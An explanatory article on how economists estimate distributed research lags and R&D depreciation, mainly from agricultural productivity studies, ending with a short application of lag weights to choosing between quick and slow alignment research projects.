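# How Long Basic Research Takes to Pay Off: Distributed Lag Estimates in Economics and Their Use in Valuing Alignment Research

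## What a research lag is and how economists write it down

A research lag is the time between spending money on research and getting something useful out of it. The benefits are usually spread over many years. A plant-breeding programme that starts this year yields nothing for several years, then a little, then much more as farmers take up the new seed, and eventually less as better seed replaces it. Economists who measure the returns to research try to describe this whole path by relating productivity in a given year to research spending in many earlier years, each with its own weight. They call the pattern of weights a distributed lag.

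*The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, by Alston, Pardey and colleagues, dates the field to T. W. Schultz's work in the 1950s. Schultz in 1953 and Zvi Griliches in 1958 published the first estimates of the returns to public research spending, with Griliches studying hybrid corn. In 1964 Griliches added research to a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. He set out the general framework in 1979, in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*. There he observed that case studies of single inventions are rich in detail but tend to cover famous successes, which makes it hard to generalize from them. An equation fitted to all output and all research spending avoids that problem, but it has to infer causes from quantities that mostly rise together. Griliches used it anyway because it was the only general method available.

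The length of the lag affects how quickly a government can reverse a slowdown in productivity growth. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, were worried about such a slowdown on American farms. If lags were short, the government could spend more on research and growth would recover in reasonable time. But they believed lags were so long that even an immediate reform might have little effect before the middle of the century.

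### Productivity, and what it misses

The outcome in these studies is usually total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs. Many agricultural studies call it multifactor productivity. Unlike labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, TFP also accounts for capital and for changes in the make-up of the workforce. Statisticians compute it by dividing an index of output by an index of combined inputs, so TFP growth is roughly output growth minus input growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that in US private businesses outside farming, output grew 2.6 percent in 2025, combined inputs 1.7 percent and TFP 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded).

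According to the USDA Economic Research Service's data series *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, farm output grew 1.52 percent a year between 1948 and 2023, while inputs grew only 0.12 percent. The remaining 1.40 percent a year is TFP growth. Compared with 1948, farms in 2023 used 76 percent less labour, 28 percent less land, and about twice as much fuel, chemicals and other purchased materials, yet they produced roughly three times as much.

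TFP is a remainder, and research is only one of the things that affect it. It rises when breeders produce better seed, but also when farms reorganise, and it falls in a drought. In the same series it grew 0.02 percent a year from 1948 to 1953 and 3.67 percent a year from 1957 to 1960. Swings of that size make the effect of research spending hard to detect, which is one reason the studies need decades of data.

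Some benefits of research never appear in productivity statistics. Griliches gives the example of NASA developing a much better colour film and letting anyone make it. The film sells at the old price of $1 a roll, and sales rise from 8,000 rolls to 10,000. Costs and revenue both rise by a quarter, so measured productivity does not change, although the true gain is about fiftyfold. Statistics for defence, space and health had a cruder problem because they measured output by inputs. Griliches estimated that about half of all reported research spending went to areas where the statistics could not capture the direct contribution of research. The lags in this literature therefore measure the time until research affects *measured* productivity, and they leave out research whose benefits the statistics miss.

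### Basic research, applied research and development

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which countries use as a guide for collecting research statistics, divides research and development (R&D) into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of things, with no particular use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge from research and experience to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones. In plant science, studying how mutations in a genome change a plant's traits is basic research. Searching wild potato genomes for blight-resistance genes to protect crop potatoes is applied research. Building a gene-editing tool from knowledge of how enzymes cut DNA is experimental development.

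The OECD offers two tests for classifying a project: how far off its usable results are likely to be, and how wide a range of uses they might have. A long expected lag is thus close to being part of the definition of basic research. But development work can raise questions for basic research, and basic research sometimes leads straight to a product, so the types of research don't follow a fixed sequence.

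Development accounted for 67 percent of US R&D spending in 2023, applied research for 19 percent and basic research for 15 percent, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics. Lag studies often combine the three. Alston and colleagues describe a lag estimated on total agricultural spending as an average over everything from farm advice, which can pay off quickly, to genomics, which may take much longer than ordinary breeding. That average is probably shorter than the lag for basic research alone.

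### From yearly spending to a knowledge stock

The $937 billion is a flow, an amount per year. What raises productivity is the knowledge that people can use now, whichever year's budget paid for it. Economists call this the knowledge stock and write it K. Nobody observes it directly. A second-hand machine has a market price, but most research results do not, so economists build K from the spending side:

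Kₜ = w₀Rₜ + w₁Rₜ₋₁ + w₂Rₜ₋₂ + …

Here Rₜ is research spending in year t. The lag weight wₛ is the share of a unit of spending that counts toward the knowledge stock s years later.

The stock then enters the production function, Yₜ = F(Xₜ, Kₜ, uₜ). Y is output, X is an index of ordinary inputs such as labour and machinery, and u stands for everything unmeasured. Griliches gave F the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the inputs multiply together, each raised to a fixed power. If doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, dividing both sides by X leaves TFP, which is A = Y/X. In logarithms the equation becomes

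ln Aₜ = c + β ln Kₜ + μt + uₜ

where c is a constant and μt is a steady trend from causes other than research. The coefficient β is the research elasticity, the percentage change in productivity that goes with a one percent change in the knowledge stock. With an elasticity of 0.3, a stock 10 percent larger goes with productivity about 3 percent higher.

Andersen (2019), in *Knowledge productivity and the returns to agricultural research*, scales the weights to sum to one. This doesn't affect β. Doubling every weight, for example, would double K in every year, and because the equation uses the logarithm of K, only c would change. The weights therefore describe only the timing of the effect, while β measures its size.

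Because K is a weighted sum, the model assumes that the last million dollars spent in a year adds as much knowledge as the first. Griliches did not think the available data could test assumptions of that kind. It is also unclear whose spending belongs in R, since farmers in one state benefit from research in others. Andersen handles this with a second set of weights for how much one institution's research adds to another's stock of knowledge.

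Each lag weight also gives the net effect of two processes that Alston and colleagues write separately. They set this year's stock of knowledge equal to last year's stock, plus new innovations, minus knowledge that is no longer useful. The innovations depend on research over several past years, and the losses may as well. Strictly, the list of weights should never end, because some innovations (their examples are the wheel and wheat) stay in use indefinitely. In practice, economists cut the list off after some number of years and treat the result as an approximation.

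### A worked example

Suppose someone spends one unit on research in year 0, and the weights for years 0 to 4 are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The middle column of the table shows the effect of that single unit. The right-hand column shows the effect of spending one unit every year from year 0 on.

| Year | K from one unit in year 0 | K from one unit every year, starting in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
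| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Three measures summarise the pattern:

- The **gestation lag** is the years after spending in which research has little or no effect. Here it covers years 0 and 1, and the first effect comes in year 2.
- The **peak lag** is the number of years from spending to the largest yearly effect, here 3.
- The **mean lag** is the average delay, with each year counted in proportion to its weight: (2 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.5) + (4 × 0.3) = 3.1 years.

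The peak and the mean are close in this example, but a long tail of small weights would pull the mean well past the peak.

If the steady programme spends an extra 0.1 units in a single year once K has settled at 1.0, the stock is 2 percent larger two years later, 5 percent larger after three years and 3 percent larger after four. With an elasticity of 0.3, productivity is higher by about 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9 percent in those years and then returns to its old path. Cuts take effect with the same delay. If the programme ends after year 9, K stays at 1.0 through year 11, so productivity doesn't fall for two years. K then drops to 0.8 in year 12, 0.3 in year 13 and zero in year 14.

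### Where the years go

The delay has four parts: research, development, adoption and obsolescence. Alston and colleagues trace them for a new crop variety. Breeders first cross parent lines, grow the offspring in trial plots and select the most promising. They then spend several more years testing and adjusting these lines and producing enough seed to sell. A genetically engineered variety also needs regulatory approval. Research and development together take 5 to 10 years or longer, and farmers do not benefit from the variety during that time.

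Adoption often takes another 5 to 10 years, as farmers hear about the variety, try it on their own land and plant more of it. The yearly benefit peaks 15 to 25 years after the first spending. Obsolescence follows as pests and diseases evolve to overcome the variety's resistance, or breeders release something better. Farmers gradually drop the variety, though benefits can continue for ten years or more after the peak. In the weights, research and development account for the gestation lag, adoption for the rise to the peak, and obsolescence for the decline.

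Hybrid corn followed this course at very different speeds in different places, so a lag that looks short in one state can be decades long for the country. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed a practical way to produce hybrid seed, but good commercial seed became widely available only in the early 1930s. Iowa's farmers planted hybrids on 10 percent of their corn acreage in 1936 and 90 percent four years later. Breeders had to adapt the seed to each region, however, and the national share reached 80 percent only by 1950 and nearly 100 percent by 1960.

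The parts of the lag can also change in opposite directions. Genetically engineered corn took 13 years to reach 80 percent of US acreage, compared with 19 for hybrid corn, but Alston and colleagues think regulatory approval may have added 5 to 10 years before farmers could plant it. A variety's influence also continues after farmers stop planting it, because breeders use old varieties as parents of new ones. Pioneer 2375, a wheat released in 1989, has 133 documented entries in its pedigree, 31 of them from before 1920.

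A national research budget pays for many such projects at once, at different stages. Griliches expected their lags to add up to a rather flat, roughly bell-shaped pattern. He also expected public research to have longer lags than commercial research and to lose its value more slowly, but he found it hard to see where the evidence would come from.

### Alignment research and AI timelines

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend, and on being able to tell whether they do. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and AI timelines are probability distributions over its arrival date, the year it appears. Research that matures after that date comes too late to help. Short timelines put most of the probability within a few years. A funder who can support only one alignment project may have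 to choose between a quick one, such as a better test for deception in current models, and a slow one, such as a theory of how trained systems come to have goals, which might be worth more in the end. Lag weights help with that choice because they give the share of a project's effect that comes before any given date. In the worked example, if transformative AI arrived at the end of year 2, only 0.2 of the unit would come in time. Economists estimate lag weights from long records of spending and results, which alignment research is too young to have, so the funder has to borrow weights from older fields.

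## The shape of the lag and the ageing of knowledge

The worked example used five invented weights. A real study may need fifty, one for each past year that could still matter, and the data are rarely good enough to estimate each one separately. Economists therefore pick a formula that produces all the weights from a few numbers. The choice of formula matters a great deal because some common ones put the largest effect of research in the year of the spending, and others put it decades later.

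### The geometric model

Most studies of industrial research use the geometric model:

Kₜ = (1 − d)Kₜ₋₁ + Rₜ

This year's knowledge stock is last year's stock, minus a fixed fraction d of it (the depreciation rate), plus this year's research spending. Economists already used this procedure, the perpetual inventory method, for machines and buildings, because statisticians know how much firms spend on machines but nobody counts them every year. Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, traces the method's use for research to a large project that Griliches started in 1978 at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation.

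Substituting the formula into itself shows the lag weights:

Kₜ = Rₜ + (1 − d)Rₜ₋₁ + (1 − d)²Rₜ₋₂ + …

The weight after s years is (1 − d)ˢ, or d(1 − d)ˢ if the weights are scaled to sum to one. Year 0 always has the largest weight, since the model has no gestation lag or adoption period. The weights then shrink every year but never reach zero. With d at 0.15, 44 percent of the first effect remains after five years and 20 percent after ten. The mean lag is (1 − d)/d, or about 5.7 years.

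The attraction is mostly practical, because a researcher needs only one parameter (the depreciation rate, d), a record of spending and a starting value for the stock. If annual spending R has grown at a steady rate g, the stock is roughly R/(d + g), so with 5 percent growth and 15 percent depreciation it equals about five years of current spending. Some studies use last year's spending in the formula instead of this year's, which delays every weight by a year but doesn't change the shape of the lag.

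### Shapes that start low

Agricultural economists usually choose shapes that begin at or near zero, rise and then fall. Robert Evenson used the simplest of these, an inverted V, in 1967. If the peak lag is m years, the weights are

wₛ = s/m² for s from 0 to m, and
wₛ = (2m − s)/m² for s from m to 2m.

The effect starts to grow in year 1, so there is hardly any gestation lag, and it takes exactly twice as long to end as it does to peak.

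Evenson and Wallace Huffman later used a trapezoid, which has four dates. The weights are zero until year a, rise in a straight line until year b, stay level until year c and fall in a straight line to zero at year e:

wₛ ∝ (s − a)/(b − a) from a to b,
wₛ ∝ 1 from b to c, and
wₛ ∝ (e − s)/(e − c) from c to e.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each value by the total makes the weights sum to one. A trapezoid can have a true gestation lag and a long plateau, but the researcher has to choose all four of its dates.

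Other studies use a polynomial, such as wₛ = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s². Without constraints, the polynomial can produce negative weights, which would mean that past research lowers productivity. Economists can prevent this by forcing the curve to zero just outside both ends. The quadratic then becomes wₛ ∝ (s + 1)(n + 1 − s), where n is the last year. This curve is symmetrical, so setting the length at 30 years also sets the peak lag at 15.

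The gamma distribution is more flexible:

wₛ ∝ (s + 1)^(D/(1 − D)) × Lˢ for s from 0 to n

Both D and L lie between 0 and 1. The first factor grows with s and the second shrinks, much as adoption raises the benefits of a new variety and obsolescence lowers them. The weights peak where the two effects balance, at roughly [D/(1 − D)]/(−ln L) − 1 years. With D at 0.90, the exponent is 9, and raising L from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the peak from year 12 to year 39. If D is zero, the first factor equals 1 and the weights reduce to Lˢ, the geometric model with d = 1 − L. A study that tries enough values of D and L could therefore select the geometric model if the data favoured it.

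Andersen considers the gamma distribution a good choice for agriculture because its early weights are tiny, which gives it a gestation lag without a separate parameter. Its tail never reaches zero, so the researcher has to choose a final year for the lag. Andersen thinks a total length of 35 to 50 years is probably right.

Healthcare Economist's *How does one measure the value of R&D* (2013), a blog post about work by Alston and three co-authors, plots two gamma curves, one peaking at year 13 (D = 0.80, L = 0.75) and the other at year 24 (D = 0.90, L = 0.70). The table compares them with the geometric model at 15 percent depreciation, showing each year's effect as a percentage of that curve's peak.

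| Years after spending | Geometric, d = 0.15 | Gamma, D = 0.80, L = 0.75 | Gamma, D = 0.90, L = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 44 | 34 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 9 |
| 13 | 12 | 100 | 27 |
| 24 | 2 | 43 | 100 |
| 35 | 0.3 | 8 | 53 |
| 50 | under 0.1 | 0.4 | 6 |

The share of research's payoff that arrives in the first ten years differs widely between the models. Years 0 to 9 contain 80 percent of the total weight in the geometric model, 19 percent in the gamma curve that peaks at year 13, and only 0.5 percent in the gamma curve that peaks at year 24.

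The gap between the two gamma curves is also large, though Alston and colleagues estimated both from data on US farming. The curve peaks in year 24 with the equation in logarithms and in year 13 with it in plain levels. They preferred the logarithmic version, partly because it fitted better.

### Where 15 percent comes from

The usual depreciation rate of 15 percent is largely a convention. According to Hall, most researchers use it because Griliches had settled on it. Earlier practice varied. Griliches tried 0, 10 and 20 percent in a 1980 study, as did the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 1989, with 10 percent as its central figure. In 1994 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, used service lives equivalent to depreciation of about 11 percent a year. At that rate, only a tenth of today's stock would still be in use in 20 years.

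BEA returned to the question in 2007 while preparing a trial account of the country's R&D. Its reviewer found five studies of particular industries, with depreciation rates from −11 to 52 percent. A negative rate means that knowledge gains value as it ages. According to Alston and colleagues, BEA set aside one study, by Hall, because some of its rates seemed unreasonably low and the rest unreasonably high. It then averaged the rates from the other four and scaled them down so that they centred more closely on 15 percent. Alston and colleagues complain that BEA never explained what made Hall's rates unreasonable. The scaling is a bigger problem for anyone citing the result as evidence for 15 percent, because BEA had adjusted the rates toward that number.

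There is better evidence that depreciation is fast, at least for the firm that did the research. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, used the yearly fees that patent holders in several European countries had to pay to keep their patents in force. An owner should renew only while the patent's income for the year at least covers the fee. If income falls at rate d while the fee rises at rate f, the share of patents still in force after t years is proportional to

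e^(−b(f + d)t)

where b depends on how unequal the patents are in value. The yearly drop in renewals gives only the product b(f + d). But fees rose at different speeds in different countries, from about 8.5 percent a year in the Netherlands to 14.3 percent in Switzerland, and comparing countries let Pakes and Schankerman separate b from d. Using renewals in four countries from 1930 to 1939, they estimated that income from a patent fell about 25 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 36 percent.

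They checked this against a survey in which about 35 firms said how long their R&D results took to become "virtually obsolete". The averages were 8 to 11 years. If "virtually obsolete" means that income has fallen to a tenth of its initial level, the implied annual decay rate is 21 to 29 percent. A rate of 5 percent, which some earlier work had assumed, would mean that firms call a product obsolete while it still brings in 64 percent of its initial income.

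Surveys of this kind are unreliable, though. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, describe two that the UK's Office for National Statistics ran in 2011 and 2012, covering 1,701 firms. The median life of R&D was 6 years, but two answers from the same person about the same company differed by 3.9 years on average, and answers from different people at one company by 4.5 years. The office settled on a depreciation rate of 16 percent for all industries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, recommends a ten-year life where a country has no better information, equivalent to a rate of roughly 20 percent.

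### Why depreciation is so hard to measure

Hall calls depreciation "the central unsolved problem in the measurement of the returns to R&D", although the choice of rate makes little difference to the estimated research elasticity. The stock is R/(d + g), so if growth and depreciation stay fairly constant, a different d multiplies it by the same factor every year. This leaves the elasticity unchanged, just as rescaling the weights does.

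The rate of return, however, depends on the assumed depreciation rate. Suppose the research elasticity is 0.08, and research spending is 4 percent of output and grows 5 percent a year. With 15 percent depreciation, the knowledge stock is worth 20 percent of a year's output, and one more dollar of it raises yearly output by 40 cents. Subtracting the 15 cents that the dollar loses each year leaves a net return of 25 percent. With the same elasticity, the net return is 20 percent if depreciation is 10 percent and 35 percent if it is 25 percent. A researcher can't determine from the regression which of these returns is right.

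Hall assumed that firms invest until R&D earns the return that financial markets require, then solved for the depreciation rate that would make the observed return match the required one. Using data on US manufacturing firms from 1974 to 2003, Hall found a rate near zero or even negative based on the firms' productivity, but 20 to 40 percent, depending on the period, based on their stock-market value. Both sets of estimates used the same body of data, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap. One explanation Hall offers for the negative rates is that firms in the 1970s and early 1980s invested heavily because they expected R&D to become more productive later, in which case the assumption about how firms invest fails.

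Hall also doubts that there is a single depreciation rate. How fast a firm's knowledge loses value depends on what its competitors do. Separating depreciation from the return also requires knowing the lag structure, which is hard to estimate from firm data because a firm's R&D spending changes little from year to year.

Li and Hall later built a model that needs only R&D and sales figures, and used it to estimate depreciation rates for ten US industries. The rates ran from 11 percent in pharmaceuticals to 73 percent in motor vehicles. The model assumes that research earns a normal return, which they set at 8.9 percent. Carmakers were losing money in those years, so Li and Hall also tried a return of 1 percent for them, and the estimated depreciation rate fell from 73 percent to 12 percent. For pharmaceuticals, one earlier study they survey estimated a rate of 41 percent, and another estimated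 88 to 100 percent. None of these figures seems settled, although most of the estimates for business R&D are above 15 percent.

### The argument of "Slow Magic"

Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023), in *Slow Magic*, object to the geometric model itself, whatever its rate. They say R&D takes many years to begin to affect productivity and can then go on affecting it for a long time. They argue that most industrial studies and government R&D stocks get both the delay and the duration wrong.

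Alston, Pardey and Ruttan had already set out the reasoning in 2008. A geometric curve describes a car fairly well, because a car is at its best when new, but Alston and colleagues compare research to a vineyard. The vines take 3 to 5 years to give a commercial crop and another 5 to 10 to reach their full yield, and some stay in production indefinitely. A new crop variety takes 5 to 10 years to research and develop, and by then annual depreciation of 15 percent has already written off between 56 and 80 percent of the spending.

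Lowering d makes the effects last longer, but the largest one still comes in year 0, because the model has no term for the time it takes to create or adopt knowledge. Alston and colleagues therefore think Hall's problem is not the model's only flaw. They call the geometric model implausible even for the most applied industrial research.

Unlike a machine, a research result does not wear out and loses value only when it becomes obsolete. In *Dynamics in the creation and depreciation of knowledge*, Alston, Craig and Pardey (1998) argued that the useful stock of public knowledge depreciates only gradually, if at all.

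The objection to an immediate peak seems right, because K in the productivity equation has to stand for knowledge that people can use, and a half-finished trial doesn't yet raise anyone's output. One can still defend the geometric model as a measure of what a firm owns, since the firm owns its new knowledge as soon as it has paid for the research. BEA reasons in roughly this way.

The case for very long lags in industry is weaker, because firms report short ones. Li and Hall cite a 2010 US survey of 6,381 firms in which R&D took an average of 1.94 years to begin contributing to profit. Only 1.35 percent of firms gave a figure above three years, and the drug industry had the longest average lag, at four years. Pakes and Schankerman had earlier put the average time from spending a research dollar to earning the first income from it at 1.2 to 2.5 years. These figures measure only the time to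 the first income, and sales may keep growing for years afterwards, so returns could still peak later. Firms also spend much of a project's budget late, when a product is close to market, which shortens the average. Still, the figures suggest that a geometric curve with a delay of about two years may be tolerable for ordinary product development, though it would be much harder to defend for basic research.

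The newest comparison of the models comes from the same group and also uses farm data. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) rejected the lag shapes that dominate studies of industry and economic growth, and preferred a 50-year gamma distribution. This is good evidence about agriculture, but applying it to semiconductors or software relies on analogy.

### Private income and public knowledge

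Knowledge can stay useful for a long time even when the depreciation rate is high, because the rate may measure how fast the inventor's income from the knowledge falls. When a drug's patent expires and other companies start selling copies, the inventor's income from it may collapse within a year or two. But the drug works as well as before, and more patients may take it because it is cheaper.

Economists call the decline in the owner's income from knowledge private depreciation, and the decline in its value to everyone who uses it social depreciation. Moylan and Okubo (2020), in *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts*, list the reasons R&D capital loses value: new innovations appear, the knowledge becomes less effective in production, competitors learn of it, and legal protection runs out. Only the first two can make old knowledge less useful to society. When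 competitors learn how something works, the owner loses income because more people are using the knowledge. The patent system eventually requires this wider use. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) points out that an inventor gets protection in exchange for disclosure, and that what the inventor discloses then becomes common knowledge permanently.

New innovations are a harder case. A slightly better drug can take nearly all of an older drug's sales, so the first company's loss is close to total. Society's loss depends on whether the better drug needed the earlier research. If its makers built on that research, it still contributes through the new product, but if they would have found the drug anyway, the earlier research now adds little.

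The economists who estimated the high rates acknowledged this. Pakes and Schankerman wrote that the social rate of decay "may well be smaller" than their 25 percent. Li and Hall say their model leaves out benefits to others that continue after the research stops earning profits for its owner, which they consider appropriate for measuring private returns. In *Returns to R&D and the depreciation problem*, a set of slides on bringing R&D into the national accounts, Hall asked whether the rate for the whole economy should be lower than the private one.

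This answers part of the criticism in *Slow Magic*. A rate of 15 or 25 percent may be sensible in a study of what firms earn from their own research. But the argument does not justify using that rate in an equation that relates a whole sector's productivity to everyone's research, where K should include knowledge that its first owner can no longer charge for. It also does not justify leaving out the gestation lag, since firms too have to wait before an invention brings in money. Basic research that a government funds and scientists publish may earn no private income to measure.

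### What the US statistical agencies do

Until 2013 the US national accounts treated business R&D as a running cost, like electricity. BEA now counts it as investment, along with R&D by governments and nonprofit organisations, and adds it up with the perpetual inventory method. According to Moylan and Okubo, failed projects were originally included because the returns from successful projects are enough to pay for them, and they still count.

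BEA's first trial account, in 1994, included a one-year lag. It assumed that a project took a year and held unfinished research in an inventory until then. BEA knew that another one to two years or more might pass before anyone used the results commercially, but it left that delay out. It also used straight-line depreciation, in which an asset loses the same amount every year. BEA has since moved to geometric depreciation and, as Li and Hall report, to a gestation lag of zero. It charges half a year's depreciation in the year of the investment, because firms spend the money throughout the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds the capital measures behind its TFP figures from BEA's investment data. Its usual schedule also starts each asset at full efficiency, which then declines slowly at first and faster later.

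These conventions fit basic research poorly. Moylan and Okubo note that basic research, applied research and development affect the economy with different lags, but in 1994 BEA treated all three alike because it could not produce inflation-adjusted figures for each type. In 2007 BEA based the depreciation rates for its economy-wide account on studies of business R&D alone, although the account also covered government and nonprofit research. That method may be adequate for valuing a company's patents, but applying it to publicly funded science would probably date the benefits too early and write them off while people were still using the knowledge.

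## How the lag weights are estimated

Economists can also choose a lag by trying several shapes and keeping the one that best fits past productivity. This method needs decades of data and usually reveals more about the total effect of research than about its timing.

### The steps of an estimation

Estimating the lag weights starts with two data series, one for productivity and one for research spending. The spending series has to begin much earlier because, with a 50-year lag, productivity in 1949 depends on spending as far back as 1900. Alston and colleagues matched US farm productivity from 1949 to 2002 with public spending on research and farm advice since 1890.

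Old research budgets take work to assemble. Pardey and Craig (1987), in *Dynamics of the Agricultural Research and Output Relationship*, combined reports from state experiment stations with congressional budget documents, then adjusted running costs, buildings and equipment for inflation, each with its own price index. Thirtle, Piesse and Schimmelpfennig, in *Modeling the length and shape of the R&D lag*, had British research budgets only from 1940, so for one of their lags they had to assume that spending in each of the ten years before 1940 was the same as in 1940.

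The economist then picks a lag family and a maximum length, sets the parameters and computes the knowledge stock for each year. The economist next regresses log productivity on the log of the stock, often including a weather index. The regression gives an elasticity and errors, which are the gaps between actual and fitted productivity. The economist repeats these steps with other parameters or another family, and prefers the lag with the smallest errors. If some candidates have more parameters than others, the comparison should penalize the extra ones.

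### Why a regression cannot find each weight separately

A regression could estimate a separate coefficient for every past year instead of using a lag family, but a 50-year lag would need about 50 coefficients, and a national series from 1949 to 2002 has only 54 observations. The bigger problem is collinearity. Research budgets change slowly, so spending 10 years ago and spending 11 years ago are nearly the same series.

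In the invented example below, only those two years matter, and each has a true weight of 0.5. The last three columns show the knowledge stock under the true weights and under two wrong pairs, with the weight for 11 years ago listed first.

| Spending 11 years ago | Spending 10 years ago | Stock, weights 0.5 and 0.5 (true) | Stock, weights 0 and 0.985 | Stock, weights −0.53 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
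| 100 | 103 | 101.5 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| 103 | 106 | 104.5 | 104.4 | 104.4 |
| 106 | 110 | 108.0 | 108.4 | 108.8 |
| 110 | 113 | 111.5 | 111.3 | 111.2 |
| 113 | 116 | 114.5 | 114.3 | 114.1 |

The wrong stocks never differ from the true one by more than 0.8 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, that changes productivity by less than a quarter of a percent, which the effect of a dry summer could easily hide. Yet one wrong pair of weights implies that research from 11 years ago is useless, and the other implies that it is harmful. Because the correlation between the two spending columns is 0.996, the standard error of each coefficient is about 12 times what it would be if the columns were unrelated. Making up the lost precision would take roughly 137 times as many years of data.

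But the weights in the three pairs add up to 1, 0.985 and 0.97, so a regression can estimate the combined effect of the two years fairly well even though it cannot divide that effect between them.

In a 1967 passage quoted in Poirier's *Spline Lags* (1975), Griliches warned that progress would be slow until economists had a better theory of what the lag should look like. In 1979 he advised them to assume a shape based on prior knowledge and general considerations, which he called "a moderation of our demands on the data". Prior knowledge includes, for example, the histories of individual crop varieties. Any lag estimated this way is partly an assumption, and the published standard errors do not include the chance that the assumption is wrong.

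Griliches thought records from individual firms would help, because one firm's research budget varies much more than a whole industry's. But firm data mainly show what the firm itself earns from its research, and the records are often short. To identify any of the lag weights, Pakes and Griliches, in *Estimating Distributed Lags in Short Panels with an Application to the Specification*, had to make assumptions about the effect of spending from before the records began.

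### Koyck, Almon and free-form lags

L. M. Koyck's solution, from 1954, was to assume that the weights shrink by a constant proportion each year. In the notation of Portland State University's *Distributed Lag Models*, they are (1 − λ)λˢ, which is the geometric model with λ = 1 − d. If y is productivity and x is research spending, both in logarithms, then

yₜ = a + β(1 − λ)(xₜ + λxₜ₋₁ + λ²xₜ₋₂ + …) + uₜ

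Writing the same equation for the year before, multiplying it by λ and subtracting it cancels nearly everything:

yₜ = a(1 − λ) + β(1 − λ)xₜ + λyₜ₋₁ + (uₜ − λuₜ₋₁)

Instead of an endless list of past budgets, the equation now contains only this year's spending and last year's productivity. Suppose their coefficients are 0.05 and 0.8. The total effect β is then 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25, and the mean lag is 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 years. If the second coefficient, λ, were 0.9, the total effect would be 0.5 and the mean lag nine years, so a small error in λ changes both estimates a lot. Such errors are likely because last year's productivity contains uₜ₋₁, which is also part of the new error term, and this biases an ordinary regression. Productivity may also be slow to change for reasons unrelated to research, and the estimate of λ will partly reflect that.

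Koyck's method also puts the largest effect in year 0. Solow's *On a Family of Lag Distributions* (1960) extended it to a family of curves that can rise to a single peak before they fall. One of these curves has weights proportional to (s + 1)(s + 2)λˢ and peaks in year 11 when λ is 0.85.

Shirley Almon's method, from 1965, assumes that the weights lie on a polynomial. With a quadratic, wₛ = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s², the weighted sum of past spending becomes

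c₀ΣRₜ₋ₛ + c₁ΣsRₜ₋ₛ + c₂Σs²Rₜ₋ₛ

The economist can compute the three sums first, then estimate three coefficients instead of 30. This forces the weight for year 11 to be close to those for years 10 and 12, which seems reasonable for a national budget. But the method offers no real guidance on choosing the lag length or polynomial degree, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lags, Distributed*, and the three sums are likely to be collinear themselves. Poirier proposed splines, which join several short polynomials end to end to allow more varied shapes.

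A free-form lag imposes only a maximum length. Pardey and Craig regressed US farm output on 30 past years of research spending and ten past years of output. They estimated 40 coefficients from at most 65 years of data, so the individual weights could not be reliable. But Pardey and Craig could still test whether a group of weights was zero. The weights for years 23 to 29 were jointly significant, and they concluded that research affects output for at least 30 years. This evidence about the length of the lag does not depend on assuming a gamma curve or a trapezoid, but it doesn't show where the peak is.

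### Grid search and Bayesian priors

A gamma curve has two parameters, D and L, so a computer can try many combinations of values. Andersen reports that Alston and three co-authors tried 64 combinations for US agriculture. They built a knowledge stock for each one and compared how well the stocks accounted for productivity. The curve that peaks in year 24 fit best.

A grid search lets the peak fall almost anywhere, but every candidate in this one had a single peak and ended after 50 years, so the search could not have found a second peak or a longer lag. The final regression also treats the selected D and L as known, so its standard error for the elasticity omits the uncertainty about the lag.

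Bayesian methods keep that uncertainty. The economist starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of D and L, and shifts probability toward values that make the observed productivity figures more likely. The result is a range of plausible curves. *R&D Spending, Knowledge Capital, and Agricultural Productivity Growth* (Baldos, Viens and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to US public farm research. In a preliminary 2015 version, the average peak came around year 23 when the equation was in logarithms and year 18 when it was in levels, and the early and late weights were very uncertain.

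The peak at year 23 only weakly confirms the grid search, because Baldos and colleagues took their priors from the gamma curves that Alston's group had found to fit best, and the two studies cover largely the same history of US farming. In the logarithmic version, the range of likely values for D and L was as wide after they used the data as before, so the data added little information about the curve's shape.

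### Trends that rise together

Productivity and research spending both rose for most of the twentieth century, but so did many other things, and each can appear to explain productivity on its own. In British farming between 1953 and 2005, Thirtle and colleagues found that research spending 12 years earlier accounted for 98 percent of the variation in productivity. Farm size on its own accounted for 94 percent, and patents on farm machinery for 91 percent.

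A time trend should separate the effect of research from other steady causes of growth, but a knowledge stock is so smooth that it is nearly collinear with the trend. Andersen leaves the trend out because including it typically makes the elasticity statistically insignificant. That reason is uncomfortable because, if better schooling raised productivity steadily over the same years, the elasticity will include that effect and be too high.

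A common trend distorts the estimated lag less, because a steady rise fits almost any lag equally well. The lag has to be estimated from the years when spending or productivity changed course, and there may be only a few. In Britain, severe cuts to farm research began in 1982, and productivity growth nearly stopped after 1983. If research takes 12 years to affect farms, the cuts came far too late to cause that slowdown, despite the 98 percent fit.

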